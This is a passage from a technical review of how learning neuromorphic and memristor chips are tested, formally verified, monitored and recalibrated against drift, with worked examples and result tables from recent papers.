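Test inputs can change a learning network even when the test writes nothing, because the learning rule responds to them as it would to any other input. The chip must switch learning off during the test and restore any fading traces and membrane potentials afterwards. Even with learning off, reading analogue devices can disturb them. Xun proposes a circuit that can read a device in both directions, monitors its state and reverses the slow change caused by reading. Simulations of a storage array and of a network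 running on a crossbar supported the idea.

### Ninety-nine passed tests

A chip design can pass every test and still leave much of its behavior unverified. *Design and Development of a Neuromorphic Silicon Suite* (Kumaresan and Sivasubramani, 2026) presents four small digital blocks and 99 directed tests, in which an engineer chooses the inputs and the expected result. The blocks passed all 99 tests.

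| Block | Tests |
|---|---|
| Sensor for temperature, voltage and manufacturing differences | 29 |
| Spiking neuron with random firing | 18 |
| Learning controller based on spike timing | 22 |
| Controller that writes and reads a memristor crossbar | 30 |

These tests check the design for mistakes, whereas a manufacturing test checks each chip for defects. They cover resets, settings, the calculation of weight changes, every operating mode of the crossbar controller, and awkward cases such as a voltage sweep with a step of zero. For three blocks, the tests also passed on the final network of logic gates, so the translation from code to gates did not break the tested behaviour. The sensor is an exception because its oscillators are loops that a logic simulator cannot handle, so the tests used ordinary clock signals instead.

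Directed tests check chosen cases. The learning controller has 212 one-bit storage elements, which allow about 7 × 10⁶³ combinations, although many can never occur. The controller also has a documented limit that a user could easily overlook. It uses only the last two binary digits of the time between two spikes. If the user sets a learning window longer than three time steps, spikes five steps apart cause the same weight change as spikes one step apart.

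Kumaresan and Sivasubramani simulated each block separately and reported no results from a manufactured chip. No memristors were attached to the crossbar controller. The tests show that the learning controller calculates the intended update in the tested cases. They do not cover a weight change passing from the learning controller to the crossbar controller, or measure how far a real device's conductance would then move.

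## Formal verification of analogue and spiking networks

A proof covers every case its model allows, unlike a set of directed tests. Since 2025, German research groups have published such proofs for analogue neural network hardware. All of them concern small circuits with fixed weights, and proving anything about a chip whose weights change is much harder.

### Reachability analysis

The main method is reachability analysis. It replaces each uncertain number with the set of values it may have, then calculates the set of outputs each layer can produce, one layer at a time. If the final set contains no unsafe outputs, no behaviour that the model allows is unsafe.

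The exact set of possible outputs usually takes too much computation to find, because the number of cases can double with every unit. The method therefore calculates an enclosure, which contains every possible output and perhaps some impossible ones. If the enclosure overlaps the unsafe region, the proof fails, but the chip may still be safe, because the overlap may contain only impossible outputs.

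How tightly the enclosure fits depends on how the engineer describes the sets. In the crossbar from the opening section, the columns carry 60 and 65 µA, and the output is their difference, −5 µA. Suppose temperature can raise or lower all four conductances together by up to 10%. If the engineer uses a separate interval for each column, the currents range from 54 to 66 µA and from 58.5 to 71.5 µA. The difference could then be anything from −17.5 to +7.5 µA, so the engineer cannot prove that it is negative.

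A zonotope represents each quantity as a centre plus multiples of symbols that range from −1 to 1, and quantities affected by the same cause share a symbol. If e represents temperature, the column currents are 60 + 6e and 65 + 6.5e µA, and their difference is −5 − 0.5e µA. This is always between −5.5 and −4.5 µA, so the proof succeeds.

Activation functions loosen the bounds further. ReLU, a common one, keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. If its input x ranges from −1 to 3, the true output ranges from 0 to 3, but a zonotope cannot represent the kink at zero. The verifier can instead approximate ReLU with the line 0.75x + 0.375 and an error of ±0.375, which gives a range from −0.75 to 3. The extra width carries into the next layer, where it can grow.

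### The largest error of one array

The published proof that comes closest to covering a memristor crossbar is for a single array, not a whole network. In *Formal Verification of Error Bounds for Resistive-Switching-based Multilevel Matrix-Vector Multipliers*, Coşkun, Jha and colleagues (2025) calculated the largest possible difference between a column's correct result and the result its devices produce.

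Each current rises with conductance and voltage, so the worst case has all conductances and voltages at their highest values or all at their lowest. That still leaves every combination of weights and inputs to search, about 8 × 10²⁸ for 32 devices with four weight levels and inputs of 0 or 1. Coşkun and colleagues avoided trying them all by building up the answer from shorter columns, storing only the most extreme current possible for each correct result. This took 40 seconds for a column of 20 devices with eight levels for both weights and inputs, while their next-best method had not finished after 24 hours.

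The method was applied to measurements from a real 32 by 32 array of floating-gate transistors, which store weights as conductances, much as memristors do. Each column's correct result lies between 0 and 96.

| Assumption about the conductances | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| Range measured on the array | 96 |
| Within 10% of the nominal values | 20.29 |
| Exactly at the nominal values | 11.35 |
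| Exactly at the nominal values, with the top level lowered | 4.08 |

The first result covers the full output range because the measured conductances at every level went down to zero. The model must therefore allow for a column in which all 32 devices have zero conductance, however unlikely that is. Coşkun and colleagues concluded that the technology was not ready for safety-critical uses that need guaranteed error limits.

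The third row shows an error that better writing of the conductances could not remove. The nominal conductance of level 3 was 2.17 times that of level 2, instead of about 1.5 times. The method also returns the weights and inputs that cause the largest error, and these pointed to level 3. Lowering its conductance from 4.98 to 3.45 µS removed most of the remaining error.

### Whole networks with mismatched transistors

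Abu-Haeyeh, Bartelsmeier and colleagues (2025), in *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks With Device Mismatch Variations*, verified complete networks on a different kind of circuit. Each weight is a six-bit number in a digital register, whose bits switch transistors on and off to scale an analogue current. The stored weights are therefore exact, but the transistors that apply them differ slightly from one another, a variation called mismatch.

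The team modelled mismatch as an error in each neuron's output:

actual output = intended output · (1 + αε),

where ε can be anything from −1 to 1 and differs from neuron to neuron. The constant α is larger for the first layer, whose circuits contain more transistors. The team set it by simulating a circuit of only two neurons, which took 75 seconds, and could then reuse it for larger networks.

They compared zonotopes with a method that splits the set wherever a ReLU input could be positive or negative. Splitting represents the ReLU exactly, but ten such units can produce up to 1,024 pieces. For a network that sorts iris flowers into three species, both methods took less than 0.3 seconds per calculation, compared with more than two hours for circuit simulation. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, both methods took less than a second, compared with 45 hours for simulation.

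A prediction counts as verified if the lowest possible score of the correct class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class. Without mismatch, the iris network classified 69 of 75 flowers correctly. Zonotopes verified 59 of these 69 correct predictions and splitting verified 63, so at least four of the zonotope failures occurred because the zonotopes enclosed the possible scores too loosely, not because the circuit had a weakness.

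### Polynomial zonotopes and process variation

Mismatch affects each transistor separately, whereas process variation, such as a slightly different oxide thickness across a whole chip, affects many transistors at once. Process variation changed the currents of this circuit in nonlinear, irregular ways, so Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026) needed a different model for it.

More than 50 manufacturing parameters influence the circuit. Simulations of a single neuron showed that two of them, φ₁ and φ₂, explain most of the variation in its output. Both affect the voltage at which one type of transistor switches on. The team fitted a polynomial for each of the 64 possible weight values:

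w = Σ a_lm · φ₁^l · φ₂^m + φ₃, with l + m ≤ 3.

The coefficients a_lm come from the simulations, and φ₃ accounts for the small influence of the other parameters. The 64 weight values need separate polynomials because each combination of bits switches on different transistors. Fitting the polynomials took 12 minutes, and they can be reused for any network built from the same neuron circuit.

An ordinary zonotope can include multiples of its symbols but not their squares or products. For example, a weight of 1 + 0.3e + 0.2e², with e between −1 and 1, has a true range of about 0.89 to 1.5. An ordinary zonotope has to replace e², which lies between 0 and 1, with 0.5 ± 0.5, and this widens the range to 0.7 to 1.5. A polynomial zonotope keeps the squared term, as well as the higher powers that appear when a layer multiplies weights by inputs that depend on the same parameters. In one iris example,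 the polynomial version verified the prediction, but the ordinary one's enclosure crossed the decision boundary.

The team compared the method with 1,000 circuit simulations and then calculated the network's verified accuracy, the share of test inputs that it provably classifies correctly. In the last three columns, the process parameters can deviate from their nominal values by up to one, two or three standard deviations (σ).

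| Network | Simulation | Verification | Nominal accuracy (%) | Verified, 1σ (%) | Verified, 2σ (%) | Verified, 3σ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 1.5 hours | 9.5 s | 98 | 96 | 95 | 27 |
| Iris | 14 minutes | 1.2 s | 92 | 88 | 83 | 48 |
| Digits, fully connected | 8.2 hours | 1.8 s | 87 | 78 | 71 | 59 |
| Digits, convolutional | 23 hours | 3.4 s | 93 | 81 | 64 | 28 |

The simulations ran on a server and the verification on a home computer. A designer can therefore change the circuit and check the effect within minutes, even if a new neuron design requires refitting the polynomials.

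### What a verified accuracy of 27% means

The Breast Cancer network sorts tumours into two classes, so 27% accuracy is worse than guessing. But this figure is a lower bound, and it can be far below the accuracy of the worst manufactured chip for two reasons.

One reason verified accuracy can be low is that a loose enclosure overestimates the range of possible outputs. This may have happened with the convolutional digit network. In simulations, its outputs varied much less than those of the fully connected network, yet its verified accuracy at 3σ fell further, from 93% to 28%. It has an additional layer in which overestimates can grow.

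Even with perfect enclosures, verified accuracy can be lower than the accuracy of any single chip, because an input counts as verified only if every chip in the allowed range classifies it correctly. Suppose three chips each misclassify a different one of three images. Each chip is right 67% of the time, but the verified accuracy is zero.

The bound also misses some outputs. At 3σ, the enclosures contained between 97.8% and 99.5% of the simulated outputs. If the two main parameters vary independently, about 0.5% of chips have at least one of them beyond three standard deviations, and the proof does not cover those chips. In the fully connected digit network, 2.2% of outputs fell outside the enclosures, which is more than those chips can explain. Some of these misses probably come from the fitted polynomials, which would mean that the model does not quite cover all chips within its stated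 range.

Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues concluded from the 2σ results that about 95% of the circuits would be usable. This conclusion is reasonable for the Breast Cancer network, which loses only three points, but less so for the convolutional network, which loses 29. Also, if the two parameters are independent, both stay within two standard deviations in only about 91% of chips.

The networks are small. The fully connected digit network has 2,060 weights, excluding biases, whereas *Automatic Verification of Analog and Mixed-Signal Neural Network Accelerators and Matrix Multipliers* (2025) describes accelerators with tens of thousands of synapse and neuron circuits. According to Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues, verification software can handle larger networks, but the variations in this circuit become too large to draw useful conclusions.

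Neither paper models ageing, and training takes place in software before the weights are loaded into the registers. Process variation is fixed when the chip is made, so it does not grow over time. The 2026 model also leaves out mismatch and noise, which the team plans to add. A memristor version would need shared symbols for effects such as temperature, a separate symbol for each device's error, and ranges that widen as the devices drift.

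### Proofs about digital weights

Digital weights avoid this uncertainty, but a proof must use the same arithmetic as the chip. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić warned in 2021 that most verification methods assume exact real numbers and can reach wrong conclusions about networks with coarsely rounded weights. Suppose two weights, 0.24 and 0.34, each receive an input of 1, and the output must exceed 0.5. The exact output is 0.58, which meets the requirement. If the chip rounds its weights to multiples of 0.1, it calculates 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 and violates the requirement.

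Stored bits can also change through faults or attacks. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) presents BFAVerifier, a tool for proving that an attacker who flips a few stored bits cannot cause harmful behaviour. Bit flips give a stored number a set of separate possible values instead of a continuous range. For example, flipping the lowest bit of an eight-bit whole number changes it by 1, and flipping the highest changes it by 128.

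### Model checking for spiking networks

When neurons fire at random, almost every spike pattern is possible, so knowing which ones are possible is often useless. Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a behaviour is. *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* (Zandian Jazi, De Maria and Leturc, 2026) describes CogSpike, a tool for this kind of checking, built mainly to study small circuits like those in the brain.

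Its neurons keep a leaky running total, like those in the opening section, but the total is a whole number and time advances in steps. The tool divides the possible totals into levels and gives each level a firing probability. The network then has a finite number of states, with a known probability of moving from each state to any other. The program PRISM works through all reachable states and calculates the probability of a stated property, such as "the output neuron fires within three steps". For a single neuron that stays at a level with a firing probability of 0.3, this probability is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. In a network, each spike also changes the firing probabilities of other neurons.

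The number of reachable states grows quickly as neurons are added to a chain. With ten levels and a recovery period after each spike, one neuron has 18 reachable states, a chain of two has 246, a chain of three has 13,180 and a chain of four has 362,289.

Zandian Jazi and colleagues reduced the number of states with a quotient abstraction, which merges states that behave alike. To keep strong and weak connections distinct, they rounded the weights, which range from −100 to 100, to whole numbers from −3 to 3. For a chain of four neurons without recovery periods, this reduced the reachable states from 6,917 to 88. For chains with recovery periods, they estimate that the largest they can verify within a memory limit of 2 gigabytes grows from four neurons to eight.

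Rounding can change whether a neuron fires. If a weight and the threshold are both 80, a single spike should make the neuron fire. On the coarse scale the weight becomes 2 and the threshold 3, because the tool rounds thresholds up, so the neuron does not fire. Zandian Jazi and colleagues proved that in a single step rounding can change the result only within a "gray zone" around the threshold. For a neuron with two inputs, this zone extends from about 33 below the threshold to 67 above it.

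That rounding is too coarse for small changes in conductance. In the opening section, raising a weight from 0.40 to 0.41 made an otherwise silent neuron fire. On a scale where the threshold is 100, these weights are 40 and 41, and both round to 1. A finer scale would separate them but lose much of the reduction in states.

The tool also treats weights as constants. If learning could change them, every weight would become part of the state. With seven possible values per weight, a chain with four connections could have up to 7⁴ = 2,401 times as many states.

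### A proof that expires

Learning has a similar effect on reachability analysis, because the set of possible weights grows with every update. Take a unit with inputs of 1 and 0.5 and weights of 0.8 and −0.4, each uncertain by up to 0.05. The output must stay above 0.5. Its lowest possible value is

0.75 × 1 − 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.525,

so the requirement holds. Now suppose that each update can move each weight by up to 0.01 in either direction. An update can then lower the guaranteed minimum by 0.01 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.015.

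| Updates since the proof | First weight | Second weight | Guaranteed minimum | Still above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 to 0.85 | −0.45 to −0.35 | 0.525 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.74 to 0.86 | −0.46 to −0.34 | 0.510 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.73 to 0.87 | −0.47 to −0.33 | 0.495 | No |

The guarantee holds after one update but not after two. The second update may even have raised the output, and the chip may still work perfectly, but the original proof no longer shows that it does.

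For a single unit with fixed inputs, the guarantee lasts for n updates as long as

n · δ · Σ|x_j| < m − r,

where δ is the largest change per weight, x_j are the inputs, m is the original guaranteed minimum and r is the required output. Many inputs make this condition strict. A unit with 256 inputs of 1 and a margin of 1 loses 2.56 with each update of this size, so its guarantee does not survive even one. In a network with several layers, the loss can also grow from layer to layer.

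Why a proof becomes invalid depends on the kind of chip. If the chip stores fixed weights in analogue devices, the main cause is drift over time. If drift widens the tolerance of both weights in the example by 0.01 for every tenfold increase in time since writing, a proof that is valid after one day remains valid until about day 46. If the devices also learn, weight updates use up the same margin as drift. An engineer can renew the proof by reading the devices, but the new calculation starts with the uncertainty of those readings.

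When learning takes place in digital memory, the starting weights are known exactly, so the guaranteed minimum is 0.6 and the guarantee lasts for six updates instead of one. A log also gives the exact weights after each update, so another computer can repeat the proof without accumulating uncertainty. Repeating the proof might take seconds for a small network, but a chip may update its weights many times a second. A monograph by Singh and colleagues (2025) covers incremental analysis, which reuses parts of an earlier analysis after a small change and could reduce this delay.

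### Bounding every possible result of training

The example assumes a limit on each update, but in practice the learning rule and the data determine how far the weights move. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) calculate an enclosure of all the weights a software network could reach if someone changed part of its training data. They use it to prove, for example, that an attacker cannot change a certain prediction by replacing a few training examples.

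The method computes each step of gradient descent with sets of possible values instead of single numbers. Suppose each update averages the gradients of ten examples, the software limits every gradient to between −1 and 1, and the attacker can replace one example. The attacker can then change the average gradient by at most 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.05, a weight after the first update can differ by at most 0.01 from its value without the attack, the same limit as in the expiring proof.

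From the second update on, the gradients are uncertain too, because they depend on weights that are already uncertain. The enclosure can then grow even where the true uncertainty shrinks. Under the rule w_new = w + 0.1 · (u − w) from an earlier section, a weight that starts between 0.4 and 0.6 ends between 0.79 and 0.86 after ten inputs of u = +1. Simple interval arithmetic treats the two appearances of w as if they could have different values, so each step widens the interval by 10% instead of narrowing it by 10%. After ten steps the enclosure runs from 0.57 to 1.09, which contains the true range but is more than seven times as wide.

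Sosnin and colleagues found that intervals often gave useful guarantees only with large batches of examples or few passes through the data, but chips that learn in operation tend to make many updates, each from a single example. The researchers also describe exact formulations that preserve the relationships between all the quantities, but the time needed to solve these can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

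The guarantees assume that the starting weights, the order of the examples and the settings of the learning rule are fixed. A digital chip with a complete log can meet these conditions when an engineer analyses its past learning. Memristors do not have exact starting weights, and the same update can change two memristors by different amounts. The enclosure would have to cover these device errors at every step, as well as changes in the data.

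### A region in which every update is safe

An engineer can limit the weights' values in advance instead of following the updates. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) look for a region around the trained weights in which every network meets a requirement, such as 90% accuracy on the original task. Any method can then be used to train the network on new data. If an update would take a weight outside the region, the software sets that weight to the nearest allowed value.

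In the two-weight example with exact starting weights, the first weight may move by up to r₁ and the second by up to r₂ as long as r₁ + 0.5 · r₂ stays below 0.1. Limits of just under 0.05 and 0.10 give the largest rectangle of allowed changes. The second weight can move further because its input is smaller. If an update would set the first weight to 0.70, the software stores a value just above 0.75 instead. The output therefore stays above 0.5, and the proof remains valid, after any number of updates.

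For a real network, an optimisation procedure enlarges the region while interval calculations check the requirement. The guarantee is for all inputs of the original task, but the check uses only a sample of them, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues subtract a safety margin. With 1,000 independent examples and 95% confidence, the margin for accuracy is 3.9 percentage points. The guarantee covers only inputs that resemble the sample, so it would not apply to a robot that moves to a new kind of terrain.

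Keeping the weights inside the region can make it hard for a network to learn anything new. In one experiment, a network that had learned to recognise two digits then had to learn two others. With the basic method, its average accuracy on the second pair was 20%. Accuracy rose to 73% when the team used some data from the second task in advance to decide which 82.5% of the weights to freeze. If a network learns several tasks in a row, each task adds its own region, and the weights must stay where all the regions overlap.

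The bounds from interval calculations also become looser in deeper networks, which can leave the early layers with almost no room to change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore kept a large language model fixed in text-classification tests and updated only one layer on top of it. Akida and the STELLAR demonstration also learn only in the last layer, so this approach would suit them better than a chip that changes every layer.

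### What a memristor chip would need

Software can set a weight to exactly 0.75, but a memristor chip has to approximate it by adjusting two conductances with imprecise pulses. The safe region must leave room for error in the devices. In the example, if both weights have the same margin, each may move by just under 0.067. An uncertainty of 0.05 in each weight leaves less than 0.017 for learning and drift combined. Drift can also move a weight out of the region when the chip is not learning, so the chip would have to check its devices regularly.

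A limit per pulse is also hard to justify. Dupuis and colleagues found far more large conductance steps than a normal distribution would produce. If one pulse in a million exceeded the assumed limit, a chip with a million devices that each receive 1,000 pulses would have about 1,000 violations. An engineer could instead prove that violations are rare enough, but this requires the kind of statistical prediction described earlier, including any causes that affect many devices at once. For a strict guarantee, the chip would have to read each device after writing it and correct any overshoot before using the weight, which adds the overhead of program-and-verify to every update.

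A digital chip can enforce the limits exactly, but the region must include everything that learning can change. The network on Loihi 2 never altered a stored prototype, yet its accuracy on older objects fell as it added new ones. A region that covered only the existing prototypes would not have accounted for this loss, so the proof would also have to cover the still-unused neurons.

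## Monitoring, limiting and reversing changes in operation

A safe region keeps a learning chip's behaviour within proven limits, but it can leave the network too little room to learn. Engineers can also limit which weights change and how often, test the chip at intervals, and restore an earlier state if it fails a test. These measures give weaker assurance than a proof, but they work on networks too large to verify.

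### Freezing layers and capping pulses

Freezing most of a network leaves fewer weights to monitor. In the STELLAR demonstration, only 1,000 of 79,400 weights could be trained on the chip. Renaudineau and colleagues froze the image network that feeds their bear classifier and trained one memristor layer at a time, which also took fewer pulses than training both together.

A partly frozen chip can only recombine features that its frozen layers already extract. If those layers respond identically to wet grass and deep mud, a robot cannot learn to tell them apart. Freezing also gives limited protection against unwanted changes. Frozen weights in analogue devices still drift, and a bad update to the trainable last layer can change every output, even if that layer holds only a small share of the weights.

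A cap on the number of pulses per device limits how far each weight can move. Renaudineau and colleagues recommend such caps to keep their memristors out of the range in which weak resets have irregular effects, and they chose training settings that combined high accuracy with few pulses. Once a device reaches its cap, it cannot be trained further until the controller restores its pair to high conductance and rewrites the weight.

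Capping the number of pulses only roughly limits the change in conductance. At the average step that Dupuis and colleagues measured in filamentary cells, 1,000 pulses lower the conductance by 3.2 µS, but a device whose steps are three times as large loses 9.6 µS. If many weights move in the same direction, even small changes may add up to a large change in an output.

### Learning periods and repeated tests

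Engineers can restrict a chip's learning to set periods, for example while it charges at night, and keep its learning circuits off the rest of the time. They can then test each new set of weights before it goes into use. On a digital chip, the tested weights stay unchanged until the next learning period, but on an analogue chip they start to drift immediately, fastest in freshly written devices.

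Nightly learning slows adaptation. The four-legged robot described earlier adapted to an unfamiliar outdoor area after entering it. With nightly learning, it would have assessed that ground using its old weights all day.

The obvious test after each period of operation is to run a fixed set of inputs and compare the outputs with the previous ones. The comparison should cover individual outputs, since overall accuracy can stay the same while many of them change.

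A fixed test set can miss rare problems. If an update causes errors on one input in 1,000 that the chip previously got right, a random test set of 540 images, about the size of the one in the bear experiments, has a 58% chance of including none of the affected inputs. The set also lacks anything new the chip has encountered since engineers assembled it, and handling new inputs is often the reason the chip learns in operation. If the controller keeps only the updates that pass, the test also becomes less informative over time, because repeated selection favours updates that happen to suit those 540 images.

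### Restoring a saved state

When a test fails, the controller can restore an earlier state. In digital memory, it does this by copying the saved bits back. The memory holds each bit as a 0 or 1, so the restored weights exactly match the saved ones, however often the controller restores them. A saved copy of a million eight-bit weights takes up one megabyte. For learning to continue exactly as before, the copy must also include the traces and random seeds. Restoring discards everything useful the chip has learned since the save, and it doesn't help if the problem began before the save.

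A saved analogue state is a list of noisy readings, and writing it back takes pulses whose effects are partly random. With the read and write errors assumed earlier for copying a chip, each restored conductance is off by about 2.2 µS. If the controller saves the restored state and restores from that copy, the error grows to 3.2 µS. Restoring from the original file each time keeps the error at about 2.2 µS.

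A network can remain fairly accurate despite such errors. IBM's *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip* (2025) describes a language model with 7.1 million weights, written into 28.3 million phase-change devices. Its average accuracy on seven language tasks was 1.8% below that of the digital reference.

Renaudineau and colleagues rewrote a trained network with program-and-verify for their 25-hour reading test, which is close to a test of restoring a learned state. The original network had scored 90.62% and the rewritten one started at 90.07%, so it would have passed an accuracy test at that point. It later lost accuracy, which suggests that restoring the conductances does not necessarily restore their stability. Restoring them also doesn't undo wear, so the devices may respond differently to the next learning pulses.

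### Recalibrating against drift

Drift can move a chip away from its tested behaviour even when learning is off. *Efficient Calibration for RRAM-based In-Memory Computing using DoRA* (2025) reports that conductance in existing resistive memory generally drifts by less than 20% of its target value. Most of this drift happens early, but the remaining error still lowers accuracy, so waiting for the devices to settle is not enough.

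The simplest correction multiplies all of a crossbar's outputs by a common scale factor. If a fixed test input produced a total current of 100 µA just after the weights were written and produces 80 µA now, the factor is 1.25. Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory*, wrote the 361,722 weights of an image-classification network into pairs of phase-change devices and simulated the rest of the network in software. Without correction, accuracy fell from 93.75% to 10%, no better than guessing, in about 1,000 seconds. With a common factor for each crossbar, accuracy stayed above 92.6% for a day.

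A correction factor shared by all devices cannot correct differences between them. It also has to change with temperature, because even in the low-drift cells of Syed and colleagues, a factor measured at one temperature may be wrong at a higher one.

Joshi and colleagues improved on the common factor by recalibrating batch normalisation, a step in many networks that brings the values in each channel of a layer to a standard average and spread. Recalibration measures the average and spread again on sample inputs, so each channel gets its own correction. Accuracy then stayed at up to 93.5% over the day. The sample inputs take up memory, and amount to about 5% of the training data according to *VeRA+*.

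Brazzini, Filippeschi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Impact of Retention Loss on Inference Accuracy*, combined the two kinds of correction. They measured 60 days of drift in floating-gate transistors, which store weights as trapped electric charge. As charge leaked away, the currents rose. A common change in the read voltage corrected the average rise, and batch normalisation dealt with the scatter between cells. The team then simulated two image networks with the measured drift statistics:

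| Days since writing | 10 classes, batch normalisation only (%) | 10 classes, both corrections (%) | 100 classes, batch normalisation only (%) | 100 classes, both corrections (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 93.7 | 93.7 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| 10 | 91.3 | 92.5 | 77.4 | 80.3 |
| 30 | 86.9 | 92.2 | 70.8 | 79.6 |
| 60 | 59.6 | 91.4 | 45.9 | 78.3 |

Calibration goes out of date as drift continues. In *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, Karfakis and Gupta (2026) simulated a network that is 76.1% accurate in software and recalibrated its batch normalisation only once, one second after writing the weights. Five days later, its accuracy was 7.2% with phase-change memory and 42.7% with resistive memory.

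Their own method transforms the weights before they are written, which makes the network less sensitive to drift. In its simplest form, the array stores R·W instead of the weights W, and digital circuits multiply the array's output by the transpose of the matrix R, which cancels R exactly. R spreads large weights over many devices. Otherwise, a few large weights would take up most of the conductance range and leave the small ones exposed to device errors. With phase-change memory, the method also uses one drift factor per layer. In simulations of several image networks, arrays calibrated only at one second after writing lost at most 1.7 percentage points of accuracy in five days. The extra digital work was less than 1% of all operations.

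*VeRA+* leaves the drifting devices alone and adds a small digital correction to each layer's output:

output = W(t) · x + b ⊙ (B · (d ⊙ (A · x))).

Here W(t) is the drifted weight matrix, A and B are fixed random matrices, ⊙ multiplies two lists element by element, and b and d are short lists of numbers. Training in software produces one pair of b and d for each stage of drift, and the chip loads the pair that matches its age. In a simulation with 100 kinds of object, ten years of drift lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 9.1%, and the correction raised it to 66.9%. The team measured its own devices for only one week, so the ten-year result depends on the drift model. Because a timer selects the pair, a chip that has aged faster in the heat would load the wrong one.

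Rewriting individual devices corrects the weights themselves, but the chip cannot do its normal work during the rewrite. *Toward Software-Equivalent Accuracy on Transformer-Based Deep Neural Networks With Analog Memory Devices* describes a trade-off between availability, writing time, endurance and temperature variation. It also notes that a model updated weekly needs to withstand only a week of drift. Rewriting the most sensitive weights first might reduce the downtime, but Qin and colleagues developed their ranking of weights for the first write, before any drift.

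All these methods assume that the intended weights stay the same. If a chip learns in analogue devices, applying a common factor can make correct weights wrong. In the earlier example of reset-only learning, a pair went from 90 and 80 µS to 40 and 30 µS and kept its correct weight of +10 µS. The total fell from 170 to 70 µS, so a factor calculated from the total current would be about 2.4 and would change the weight to +24 µS.

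### The weight-change ratio

Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, propose a running measure of how much a chip is learning, as part of a wider argument about regulation. Many neuromorphic chips can raise a one-bit flag when a learning rule updates a weight. The chip samples these flags after every N inferences and calculates

weight-change ratio = weights modified in the period / total number of weights.

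If learning changes 2,000 of 100,000 weights, the ratio is 2%. Kashif and colleagues interpret a low, steady ratio as a sign that the network is mostly frozen, and a sudden spike as a sign of adaptation, a change in the data or possible tampering. An operator could slow down or isolate a chip whose ratio exceeds a set limit, without exporting its weights.

The ratio is cheap, and it suits one task well. On a chip that should learn only in set periods, any value above zero outside those periods is a warning. It is much less reliable as a measure of how far the chip's behaviour has changed:

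| Case | Ratio | Effect on the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Phase-change image network, 1,000 seconds of uncorrected drift | 0% | Accuracy falls from 93.75% to 10% |
| Rewritten bear network, 25 hours of reading | 0% | Accuracy falls by nearly 3 points |
| Every trainable weight in the STELLAR demonstration changes | 1.3% | Any answer may change |
| Every weight on a digital chip rises by 2, then falls by 2 | 100% | None, if no weight hits a limit |

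The first two values are zero because the flags record only commanded updates, while drift, reading and heat change conductances without a command. A stuck device that does not respond to its learning pulse still adds to the count.

The ratio also counts every changed weight equally, whether it moves by 1 or by 100 and whether or not the change affects any answer. Qin and colleagues found that errors in some weights do much more harm than errors in others. Someone could therefore tamper with a few sensitive weights and stay below the limit, while ordinary learning of a new object exceeds it.

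The ratio can also depend on the length of the period. If learning modifies a random 1% of the weights each minute, the ratio is 1% over a minute and about 45% over an hour. If it modifies the same 1% every minute, the ratio is 1% over both periods. Kashif and colleagues do not suggest a numerical limit or report measurements of the ratio on a chip.

### Uncertainty estimates from device randomness

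Some memristor networks use the randomness of their devices to estimate how far to trust each answer. In a Bayesian neural network, each weight is a range of plausible values, each with its own probability. Drawing one value for every weight gives an ordinary network, and repeating the draw gives many slightly different networks. If these networks give different answers for the same input, the answer is uncertain.

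Bonnet, Hirtzlin and colleagues (2023), in *Bringing uncertainty quantification to the extreme-edge with memristor-based Bayesian neural networks*, used the random variation in writing to memristors to sample the network's weights. A memristor's average conductance largely determines how much its conductance varies, so the team added a penalty during software training that kept each weight's mean and spread within the combinations that a pair of devices can produce. They wrote 50 copies of a small heartbeat classifier into 75 arrays of 1,024 memristors. *Current Opinions on Memristor-Accelerated Machine Learning Hardware* (2025) describes read noise as another source of randomness for such networks.

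If every copy scores the same two diagnoses about equally, the heartbeat is probably ambiguous. If the copies favour different diagnoses, the heartbeat is probably unlike the training data. Bonnet and colleagues tested the second case with a type of abnormal beat that they had left out of training. Disagreement exceeded a threshold of 0.5 for 98% of these unfamiliar beats and for only about 3% of familiar ones. When one unfamiliar and one familiar beat were chosen at random, the unfamiliar beat had the higher disagreement 99% of the time with 50 copies and 96% of the time with ten.

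Even a 3% false-alarm rate is high for continuous monitoring. A heart beats about 100,000 times a day, so if 100 of those beats were of an unfamiliar kind, the network would flag 98 of them along with about 3,000 familiar ones. The network also classified only 75% of beats correctly, compared with about 80% in software. Its measure of ambiguity flagged almost all of its errors, but also 38% of its correct answers.

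The experiment does not show whether such a network would detect a bad learned state, because all the learning took place in software. There is reason to doubt that it would, because if a chip learned from wrongly labelled heartbeats, all 50 copies would learn the same mistake and could agree on it. Disagreement between copies shows how much the training data leave undetermined, but gives little evidence of whether the data were correct. Independent damage to some of the copies should be easier to notice, since it would make them differ more.

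### Handing over to a fixed controller

An uncertain answer is more useful if another system can take over. A small fixed controller with digital weights is a natural choice, because engineers can test or verify it once and it does not change afterwards. The device then needs to keep this second controller always ready and have a monitor that decides when to switch. This fails if the monitor misses a problem or notices it too late. For example, if a robot is already halfway across soft ground, the fixed controller may have no safe move left.

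In *Uncertainty-triggered wake-up enables energy-efficient, error-resilient edge AI with memristor front ends*, Ballet, Romdhane and colleagues (2026) tested a handover from a memristor system to a more capable fixed network. Their memristor chip uses four features to score each heartbeat as normal or as one of three abnormal types. A conventional processor sleeps until the chip finds an abnormal beat, a tie between normal and abnormal, or a probability of exactly zero. A zero indicates a fault because the chip's stored model never contains one. Once awake, the processor classifies the same beat with a digital network that uses 32 features.

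The team deliberately degraded the memristor chip in two ways. The F1 score below is averaged over the three abnormal beat types. It runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed beats and false alarms.

| Condition | F1, memristors alone | F1, with handover | Normal beats handed over (%) | Energy per beat (nanojoules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.88 | 100 |
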